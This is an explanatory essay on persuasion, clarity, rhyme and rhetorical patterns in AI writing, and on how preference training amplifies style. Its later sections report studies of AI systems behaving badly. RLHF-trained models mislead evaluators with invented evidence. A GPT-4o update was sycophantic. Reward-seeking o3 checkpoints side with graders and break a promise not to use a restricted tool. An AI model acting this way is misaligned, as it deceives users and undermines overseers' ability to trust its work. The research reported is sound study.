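An "aha" moment, when an answer suddenly becomes clear, is a much stronger feeling than the ease of reading smooth prose, and it brings a sense of certainty. It is also some evidence that the answer is right. According to *The Aha! Glow*, people solving anagrams, picture puzzles and magic tricks are more often right when a solution arrives with this feeling than when they work it out step by step.

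In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tested whether the feeling of an aha moment could carry over to an unrelated claim. Participants saw an incomplete statement such as "Free will is a powerful ____" with the scrambled word "oinliusl" below it. They had 15 seconds to unscramble the word ("illusion"), then saw the full statement, rated its truth from 1 to 12, and reported whether they had felt an aha moment. Solving an anagram gives no evidence about free will, so it should not have affected the rating.

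The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 1,500 people each time. In the first run, statements averaged 7.21 when people reported an aha moment and 6.35 when they did not (*d* = 0.23). The second run gave almost the same result, at 7.34 and 6.52.

Another experiment varied when participants solved the anagram. Some solved it as part of the statement, as before. Others solved it on its own and saw the statement ten seconds later. The average rating was 6.94 in the first group and 5.98 in the second (*d* = 0.50). The second group's average was about the same as the averages of two other groups, who rated each statement before solving any related anagram.

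Laukkonen and colleagues argue that ease of processing can't explain these results. Anagrams made the statements harder to read but still raised their ratings. Among anagrams that people solved correctly, those that came with an aha moment led to higher ratings than those that didn't.

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, which gives good evidence that solving the anagram within the statement raised belief. The evidence that the aha feeling caused the increase is weaker, because nobody can assign that feeling at random. Someone who already thinks that free will is an illusion may find the missing word more easily and enjoy finding it. The ten-second delay doesn't rule this out, because participants in that group solved the anagram without seeing the statement, and their opinions could not have helped them. The most widely believed statements produced about as many aha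 moments as the least believed ones, but this doesn't show whether individuals had more aha moments for statements they agreed with.

In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, people had aha moments about incorrect solutions to anagrams that resembled words on a theme they had just been thinking about. These false insights felt weaker than real ones, so the strength of the feeling still gave some indication of whether an answer was right. But it is not always a safe guide. Laukkonen and colleagues cite the mathematician John Nash, who said he took his ideas about supernatural beings seriously because they came to him in the same way as his mathematical ones.

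### Clarity that ends an inquiry

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen focuses more on whole systems of thought than on single statements. People never have time to investigate everything fully, so they need a rough way to decide when they have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that they use the feeling of clarity, continuing while they are confused and stopping once things seem clear. This is a reasonable way to use limited time, but anyone who can produce the feeling artificially can get people to stop before they find the flaws in a system.

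Nguyen describes what an imitation of understanding would need. Real understanding brings a sudden sense that scattered facts fit together, and afterwards an ability to easily classify, explain and discuss new cases. A manipulator can design ideas that give people these experiences, and has an advantage over an honest thinker, who must also get the facts right. The imitation only has to feel complete early enough that nobody starts a thorough investigation.

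Conspiracy theories are Nguyen's first example. They attribute many unconnected events to a single hidden enemy, and believers can produce new explanations effortlessly. Believers can also dismiss contrary evidence, because the theory already predicts that corrupt scientists and journalists will reject the theory. Explaining the evidence away gives believers another satisfying sense of understanding.

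The second example involves no manipulator. At a university where Nguyen once worked, staff entered students' test scores into a system that linked each course to goals such as "critical thinking", and those goals to the university's core values. The system made it easy to show that a course served the university's mission. It made its users feel that they understood the connections, whether or not the scores measured a good education.

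Nguyen thinks that false clarity does the most harm where mistakes are hard to see. If engineers misunderstand bridges, the bridges fall down. A mistaken view about morality or a complicated social problem may never produce such an obvious failure, so people get no signal to reconsider it.

Nguyen offers the central idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. The anagram experiments support part of it by suggesting that a feeling of insight can make a claim more believable, but they did not measure whether people stopped looking for evidence. The failed attempts to improve people's puzzle-solving with hard-to-read print are evidence against a simple version of the idea, in which any difficulty prompts more thought. They are weaker evidence against Nguyen's version, which gives more weight to a full feeling of understanding than to mere ease. A direct test could give people two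 equally accurate explanations, one arranged to produce a stronger feeling of understanding, and record how many go on to read the evidence.

Nguyen recommends being suspicious of ideas that are unusually effortless and explain everything, much as people have learned to distrust food that is a little too delicious. But a correct explanation can also be easy to follow, so a reader who applied this advice to every clear explanation would reject good ones along with bad ones.

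### Persuasion that favours the truth

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander divides methods of persuasion into symmetric weapons, which work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, and asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right.

Alexander counts rhetoric and documentaries as symmetric. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, the films should be about equally convincing whatever the facts are. Logical debate is asymmetric, because in ideal conditions the side that is right can produce stronger evidence. Those conditions include two people who both want the discussion, stick to the subject and accept that they might be wrong, and Alexander admits they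 may never occur. He still recommends using symmetric methods, because opponents will, but he expects the side that is right to win with them only about half the time.

A feature of writing favours the truth if it raises belief in true claims more than in false ones, and is neutral if it raises both equally. Repetition looks roughly neutral, because Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between its effects on true and false statements. Rhyme is probably neutral too, though nobody seems to have tested it on claims that are clearly true or false.

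Whether clarity is evidence of truth depends on the kind of clarity. Short sentences and familiar words can express a falsehood as easily as a truth, but a clear account of the evidence helps readers tell which is which. Suppose two companies sell pills for joint pain and only one of the pills works. Both can write "Our formula supports healthy joints", and this vague wording protects the company whose pill does not work. If each had to state plainly how many people had taken its pill and how their pain compared with that of people given a placebo, only the company with the working pill would gain.

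The other company could invent a trial and describe it just as clearly. Clarity about evidence therefore favours the truth only if some readers check, or if companies expect to be punished for lying. Its effect also depends on what readers do with the effort that clear writing saves them. They can find mistakes more easily if they use that effort to examine the argument. But if they take clarity as a sign that they have thought enough, as Nguyen fears, it helps the writer even when the argument is wrong.

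How neutral a method is can also change with the effort it takes. In the example with 200 claims, smooth prose was a slight sign of truth until AI made it easy for everyone to produce. A reference that readers can look up is a more durable sign, because although an AI system can cite an invented study as easily as a real one, a reader who searches for the invented study will not find it.

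## Rhyme and rhetorical patterns in AI writing

Rhyme depends on sound, but language models learn mainly from written text, which they process in fragments that often don't match syllables. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) cites early studies in which models rhymed poorly, possibly for this reason. Later models rhyme much better, and researchers have worked out part of how they do it.

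### How a model plans a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, often has candidate rhyming words ready well before the end of a line. This helps because a model writes word by word, and if it looked for a rhyme only at the end, there might be no rhyming word that made sense. When the researchers asked for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

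The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to a word, a sound or an idea. They traced the rhyme through four steps:

1. The end of the first line activates features for the sound of "grab it".
2. At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, these activate features for rhyming words such as "rabbit" and "habit".
3. As the model writes the second line, the "rabbit" features make a comparison such as "like a" more likely.
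4. At the end of the line, "rabbit" becomes the most likely word.

They tested this account by changing the features. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and chose different words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, they also added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which fits the scene but no longer rhymes. In the carrot couplet, the change worked only when made at the line break.

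Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. This kind of planning covers only the next few words and does not imply a plan to influence the reader.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models, which anyone can download. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers measured the difference in a model's internal activity between first lines with different rhymes, then added that difference to its activity at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring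 above bathed in a golden light".

They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have already favored that rhyme. Larger models and those further trained to follow instructions planned more.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found less planning in the Qwen-3 family. Changing the rhyme features produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the new line set up that rhyme no better than the original line did. These models seemed to choose a rhyme early without writing the rest of the line to fit it.

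The two studies disagree partly because they used different tests. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line still hints at its rhyme after the first line is removed. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and tested whether changing the plan produces a more suitable second line, which is harder to show. Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Both found that models represent a rhyme before they reach it and that planning improves with model size.

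### How well models rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page". Smaller models did worse. Matthews and Hamilton found that larger models also rhymed a greater number of distinct words, from 3,794 for the smallest Qwen3 model they tested to 6,929 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

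Models that rhyme well in one language or form may not do so in another. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) gave models a line from a Chinese song and asked for a sentence that rhymed with its last one or two syllables.

| Model | One-syllable rhyme | Two-syllable rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 83% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 85% |

The last two models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them work through the pronunciation of each syllable. All four could give the pronunciation of Chinese characters, but the two that don't write out their reasoning could rarely use it for the harder task.

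Modern Greek is also difficult because it has several spellings for the same vowel sound, so a word's written ending is a poor guide to what it rhymes with. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, made 26 requests for short Greek poems with a particular type of rhyme. Claude 3.7 met the requirements once, and Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o never did. The researchers then added a program that checked the rhymes by fixed rules and sent mistakes back for correction, for up to 15 attempts. The success rate rose to 73% for Claude 3.7, 42% for GPT-4o and 35% for Claude 4.5.

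The near-zero scores exaggerate the weakness, because a poem could rhyme and still fail. Claude 3.7, for example, rhymed the Greek words for "hard" and "treasure", which share the consonant before the stressed vowel, and the request had ruled out such rhymes. Other attempts didn't rhyme at all.

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Scores rose with model size and with reasoning, so the leading models of late 2026 probably rhyme better, but these results don't measure how much better.

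### A million similar poems

Matthews and Hamilton had 16 open models write more than 1.1 million English poems in 15 forms and on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Ministral models began 17% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The smallest Gemma 3 model put "plea" in 53% of its poems, while no model outside the Gemma family used it in more than 2%.

The models also reused a small set of rhymes. In each model's poems, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all the rhymes counted, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. The true difference is probably smaller than this, because the human collection had only 1,442 poems. In a collection that small, most pairs appear only once or twice, which limits the share of the most common ones.

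A reader who sees a single poem can't know that its opening is one the model uses often, and may find a stock rhyme easy to follow. Someone who reads many such poems may start to recognise the pattern and trust it less.

### How readers rate AI verse

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, compared poems by ten famous poets with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. People with no special knowledge of poetry correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, slightly worse than guessing. They judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than they did the poets' own work.

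In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty and rhythm. According to Nature Asia, those who knew nothing about the authors preferred the AI poems. People told that the poems were by AI rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than people told they were by humans, regardless of who had written them.

Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were more direct and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for nonsense written by a machine. This fits the German experiments on verse, in which repeated patterns made texts more pleasing and unusual language made them less so. A model that uses stock rhymes and ordinary words produces heavily patterned verse that is easy to read. However, the famous poems and the imitations differed in much more than regularity. A direct test would have readers rate the same AI poems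 with and without their rhyme and meter.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the poems in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He may be right about their quality even though the readers preferred them, because untrained readers and critics can want different things from a poem. Most people who read persuasive text are closer to untrained readers.

Later studies have similarly found that readers can enjoy AI poems yet be prejudiced against poems they believe AI wrote. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers gave AI poems an average liking score of 2.0 and human poems 1.4. But they rated poems as less imaginative when they believed AI had written them (1.6, compared with 2.5 when they believed a human had). In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers judged 52% of a model's poems and 54% of poems by established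 poets to be written by humans. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) reports that ratings of haiku were also more closely related to who readers thought had written them than to who actually had.

These results leave open whether people like a poem because they think it is human, or think it is human because they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed data from the 230 people in Porter and Machery's second experiment who rated the poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point a poem received on the 7-point scale was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance that the rater judged it human. If people do think a poem is human because they like it, this would resemble the Keats heuristic, except that they would be treating beauty as evidence of a human author instead of evidence of truth. But people may have suspected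 who wrote a poem while they were rating it, so the order of the questions doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### Rhetorical habits in ordinary prose

People usually get verse from a model only when they ask for it. Other patterns turn up unasked, most noticeably the contrast pair, which rejects one description in order to assert another. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the classical figure of self-correction, gives a typical example: "We do not sell products. We build experiences." With capitals for the stressed syllables, one natural reading is:

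we do not SELL PROducts / we BUILD exPEriences

Each half has two strong beats and follows "we" with a verb and a plural noun. "We build experiences" alone would make the same positive claim. The first half adds a denial and sets up the rhythm.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counted such contrasts in research papers on language processing. The phrase "rather than" was about seven times as common in papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. AI probably helped write many of the 2026 papers, so the researchers also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. None of the prompts contained such a contrast. The table shows uses per 1,000 words in 200 papers from 2019 and in the models' first drafts based on them.

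| Writer | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors, 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |

The habit is therefore recent, at least in OpenAI's models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also used "rather than" in nearly every paper, though less often than the two newer OpenAI models. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite Druck and colleagues' industry study of web articles, in which GPT-6 Astra used a broader group of contrasts at about 12 times the human rate.

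Models also tend to use groups of three. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) reports an average of 7.1 per document in model-written texts and 3.7 in texts by human experts. But the models used fewer rhetorical questions than people did (2.3 per document, compared with more than 5).

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, compared 1,500 persuasive texts written by people with versions written by four models from 2024 and 2025. The AI versions generally used more content words, such as nouns and adjectives, and fewer small grammatical words. When GPT-4.1 Mini wrote freely from a one-sentence summary, noun phrases also took up more of each sentence (*d* for matched pairs = 0.76).

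Parallel clauses are harder to count automatically, but Modzelewski and colleagues measured a related feature, how much the grammar changes from one sentence to the next. It changed less in Llama 3.3's paraphrases than in the originals (*d* = −0.77). This could reflect more parallelism, but Llama also wrote longer sentences, which tend to contain the same grammatical parts even when they aren't parallel.

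### From habit to persuasion

Language models can now write dozens of rhyming slogans for a false claim in seconds, at least in English. They can also adjust their prose on request. Modzelewski and colleagues found that models used more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "best", when asked for stronger persuasion. When asked for subtler persuasion, the models used "might" more often, and the persuasion was harder to detect automatically.

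Rhetorical patterns that nobody requested are weak evidence that a model aims to persuade. A model may use contrast pairs because they were common in its training text, or because later training rewarded them for other reasons. To show an aim to persuade, a study would have to find that the patterns become more frequent when the model has something to gain from changing a reader's mind, even though nobody has asked it to.

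Counts also can't show whether the patterns persuade readers. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on A-B-B-A sentences, which are also patterned contrasts. In those experiments, the pattern barely raised accuracy ratings. Overuse may even annoy readers. Two of the researchers in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study judged uses of "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of those from 2026.

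## How training on approval or engagement rewards style

Preference training can turn a slight bias in people's choices into a strong habit in a model. People may not know they have the bias, as with the students who favoured rhyming sayings.

### From choices to scores

People choose between two answers, but training needs a score for each one. The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, use in their study of answer length. If *r* is an answer's score, the probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B is

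P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

The probability is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Suppose that people's choices depend on an answer's quality, *q*, and its style, *s*. A reward model that predicts those choices well will learn a score such as

*r* = *q* + λ*s*,

where λ is the weight that people give to style. If λ is 0.2, one extra unit of style is worth as much as a fifth of a unit of quality. Between two equally good answers, people would choose the one with an extra unit of style 55% of the time. Few people would notice such a small preference in themselves.

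### How training amplifies a preference

When developers train the language model towards high scores, they also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, training could push the model into strange text that happens to score well. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the original model writes answer *y*, and new(*y*) is the probability after training, the training maximizes the average of

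*r*(*y*) − β · log(new(*y*) / *p*(*y*)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible result, this quantity must be the same for every answer. Otherwise the model could do better by writing the answers with a higher value slightly more often. Rearranging gives

new(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

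Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two equally good answers, one of which has an extra unit of style. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the stylish answer by exp(0.4), or about 1.5, so the trained model writes it 60% of the time. A weaker penalty makes the change much larger. At β = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues normally use, the model would write the stylish answer 99% of the time, although people prefer it only 55% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this theoretical result, but it changes the model in the same direction.

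Most answers differ by degrees. Suppose that quality and style are independent of each other and that each follows a bell curve across the original model's answers. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential factor moves its centre without changing its width. Measured in its own standard deviations, each feature's average moves by

weight × standard deviation / β.

The standard deviation of quality measures only visible differences between answers, meaning those that people can judge. The table uses β = 0.5. Quality has a weight of 1, and style has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.

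| How well people can judge quality | Visible spread of quality | Shift in visible quality | Shift in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Poorly | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hardly at all | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Training improves quality five times as much as it changes style when people judge quality well, but the two shifts are equal when they judge it poorly, even though they still give quality five times the weight. The improvement in quality is also smaller than it looks, because 0.4 of a spread of 0.2 is only 0.08 units.

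Style moves by 0.4 standard deviations in every row because β stays the same. But developers might instead keep training, or weaken the penalty, until the model has changed by a set amount. For bell curves, the penalty measures that change as half the sum of the squared shifts, which is 2.08 in the first row. To reach 2.08 in the second row, quality and style would each have to move by 1.44 standard deviations. So for a given overall change, style gains most where people have trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

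### Length

Longer answers were one of the first effects of preference training that researchers noticed. Singhal and colleagues trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences and measured the length of answers in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. To find out how much of the rise in score came from length, they grouped answers by length and compared scores within each group before and after training.

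| Source of preferences | Average length before and after | Share of score gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of long answers to questions | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Votes on a technical forum | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| Artificially generated conversations | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

They also replaced the reward model, which had been trained on thousands of preferences, with a simple formula based only on length. It gave higher scores to answers close to a longer target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three sets. The results with the real reward models were about the same, at 58%, 58% and 63%.

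The judges may also have liked length, but that doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers had the original model write eight answers and picked the longest, the judges preferred it only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to learn to fill the extra space with description.

The experiment, which used small models from 2023, shows that a reward model can rely on a feature as crude as length. But length is partly a matter of content, since a longer answer usually makes more claims, and the experiment does not show how much of the extra length was useless to readers.

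### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate style from content by rewriting answers. They studied five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any general effect of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference.

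For instance, a plain answer about exercise mentioned healthy blood pressure, while its jargon-filled version used the term "hemodynamic homeostasis". Four reward models and three language models acting as judges also compared the answers. The models chose lists over prose in 89.5% of pairs and wordy answers over concise ones in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time.

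The researchers also calculated how strongly each feature was related to the choices, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked these features on the whole, and +0.36 for a strong reward model, which clearly favoured them.

The training data seems to be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The real answers with jargon may have been better in other ways, perhaps because experts wrote them, and a reward model can't easily separate the features people were responding to from those that merely accompanied them. It can therefore learn a larger λ than people have, or even one with the wrong sign.

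A style that a reward model overrates won't necessarily persuade readers. Jargon also makes text harder to read, so a reward model that favours it tends to reduce processing fluency. Vagueness is more worrying. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people choosing between answers may penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. Vagueness makes proverbs hard to check for the same reason.

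To repair the reward models, the researchers looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the answer people had rejected, kept its "rejected" label, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

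The repair worked best for vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models' preference for lists was already close to people's, so training against lists moved the models further from human preferences. A developer therefore needs to know how much people like a feature before removing a bias towards it.

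### Rankings that control for style

Public rankings give developers another reason to care about style. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people enter a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the same Bradley–Terry model. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the calculation:

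log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ · (difference in style).

Here γ has the same role as λ in the reward formula. The calculation estimates γ and each model's strength together from the votes, so a model no longer gets credit for votes that its style can explain. The style features were length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Li and colleagues divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

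The ranking changed noticeably. Two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect.

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the site's analysis of style. Length had a weight of 0.238, about eight times that of headers, the most influential kind of formatting. Very positive language had a small positive weight (0.029) and negative language a small negative one (−0.043), while emoji made almost no difference.

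Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that fell when the ranking was adjusted for style and tone. When Meta entered this version of Llama 4, it did not make clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", as the site put it in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The model's fall suggests that some of its gain from this optimization came from style, although the ranking alone can't show how Meta trained it.

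Arena has continued to correct for influences other than quality. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two corrections in May 2026 for votes from ordinary chats. One is for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for models made by the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena still maintains a dataset of style-controlled rankings for text. In June 2026 it opened a separate ranking of AI agents based on behaviour, such as how often users retry a request, instead of on votes alone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another ranking, which controls for length, formatting and loading time.

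### When style helps the reader

People often have good reasons to prefer a clear style. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a longer explanation may answer a question that a short one leaves open. In such cases, a reward model that favours these features has learned something useful about what readers need.

Some of the evidence supports this view. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people compared answers that were meant to differ only in form, and they tended to prefer lists. Li and colleagues accept that length may go with quality. Working through a problem step by step, for example, can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. A ranking that removes the effect of length would then deny the model some credit it deserved. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and suggest randomized trials of length and formatting as a better test.

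A preference for clear style doesn't show that the style helped. A reader might prefer a list because it makes the information easier to use, or because it looks thorough. Readers should make fewer mistakes following a recipe, or answer more questions correctly, if lists make information easier to use, but do no better if lists only look thorough. Votes can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a reward model trained only on votes.

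### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared approval with correctness. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more when they were right. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and once with one made for the task.

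| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The evaluators didn't seem to get lazier, since they used the full three minutes for both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

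Smoother wording doesn't seem to have been the main cause. After training, the model's arguments included more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics that were not in the passage. They were also more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Invented evidence is content, and consistency is at most partly a matter of form. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more complicated logic. People then relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

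The experiment has also drawn serious criticism from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models never saw the passages the questions were about. The model answering the questions saw only the beginning of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to find the right answer. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to reward it for doing so.

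When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages and a newer model that reasoned before each answer, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again, the newer model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. They repeated only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the tests on people. They also found cut-off text in the programming task, but it affected fewer examples.

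Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say they left the passages out deliberately, because real people don't have time to check every answer against a long document either. That is true in some situations, but the original paper didn't mention this design choice.

Both results fit the worked example. A reward model without the passage scores right and wrong answers almost the same, so training improves whatever else makes an argument score well. With the passage, the scores differ more, and correctness becomes the easier way to raise them. The original experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of what happens when judges can't check an answer, but weak evidence about preference training in general.

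### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A similar problem appeared in a product, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI believes that a new reward signal based on users' ratings, together with other changes in the update, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

When a developer combines a reward that favours agreeable answers with one that penalizes them, giving more weight to the first can change the model's behaviour even if neither reward changes. Users' ratings can be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but they sometimes favour agreement. OpenAI later wrote, in a statement that Willison quotes, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

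OpenAI released the new version after its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and gave more weight to the users' positive reactions, which were poorly suited to revealing flattery because flattery raises approval.

Flattery can change only the tone of a reply, as in "What a thoughtful question", or it can change the content, as when a model tells someone that a bad plan is good. OpenAI reported both kinds of behaviour, including replies that validated people's doubts or encouraged impulsive actions. Several parts of the update changed at once, so the episode can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

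### Reward-seeking

So far, training has only made high-scoring features more common. A more capable model might also learn what its grader (any automated process that scores its work) rewards, and adapt to that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and introduces a way to measure it.

Their first test used two ways to write the same operation in the programming language Python: a loop spread over several lines, or a more compact form called a list comprehension. The choice barely affects what the program does, so it is a matter of form. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented articles and other documents. In one set, graders rewarded comprehensions while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred loops. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking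 is

grader gap = share of comprehensions when graders prefer them − share of comprehensions when graders prefer loops.

The gap is zero if a model ignores both sides, positive if it sides with the grader, and negative if it sides with users or leaders. Using two opposite sets of documents matters because just reading about comprehensions might make a model use more of them.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. On average, later versions sided with the grader on coding style more than earlier ones did. The models' choices changed comparatively little when neither side was a grader, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

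The same method also showed an effect on honesty. In one task, a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its work only by using it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which graders rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which graders rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

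This suggests a second way for training to affect style. Under the simple formula, a style becomes common only if it earned higher scores during training. But a reward-seeking model could adopt a style that its training never rewarded, if it learned elsewhere that graders liked it. It could also write differently for different graders, which would make its style harder to predict from tests.

This evidence comes from code and simulated office tasks, and the experiment did not involve persuading anyone. The training run was meant to improve the model's abilities rather than to win people's approval. The tested versions of o3 were unfinished, so the upward trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

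### Training for engagement

Training for engagement uses the same mathematics, but *r* measures engagement instead of approval. This training could favour clear and useful answers, but it could also favour provocation or a question at the end of every reply, so results from preference training don't necessarily apply to it.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a related case, competition for an audience. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two texts, commented on them and chose one. The models learned from the winning texts and, in one version of the training, also learned to predict the audience's comments.

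The table gives the results for this second version. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and original models equally. The last column shows how often another model, GPT-4o, found misrepresentation in the sales pitches or disinformation in the other texts.

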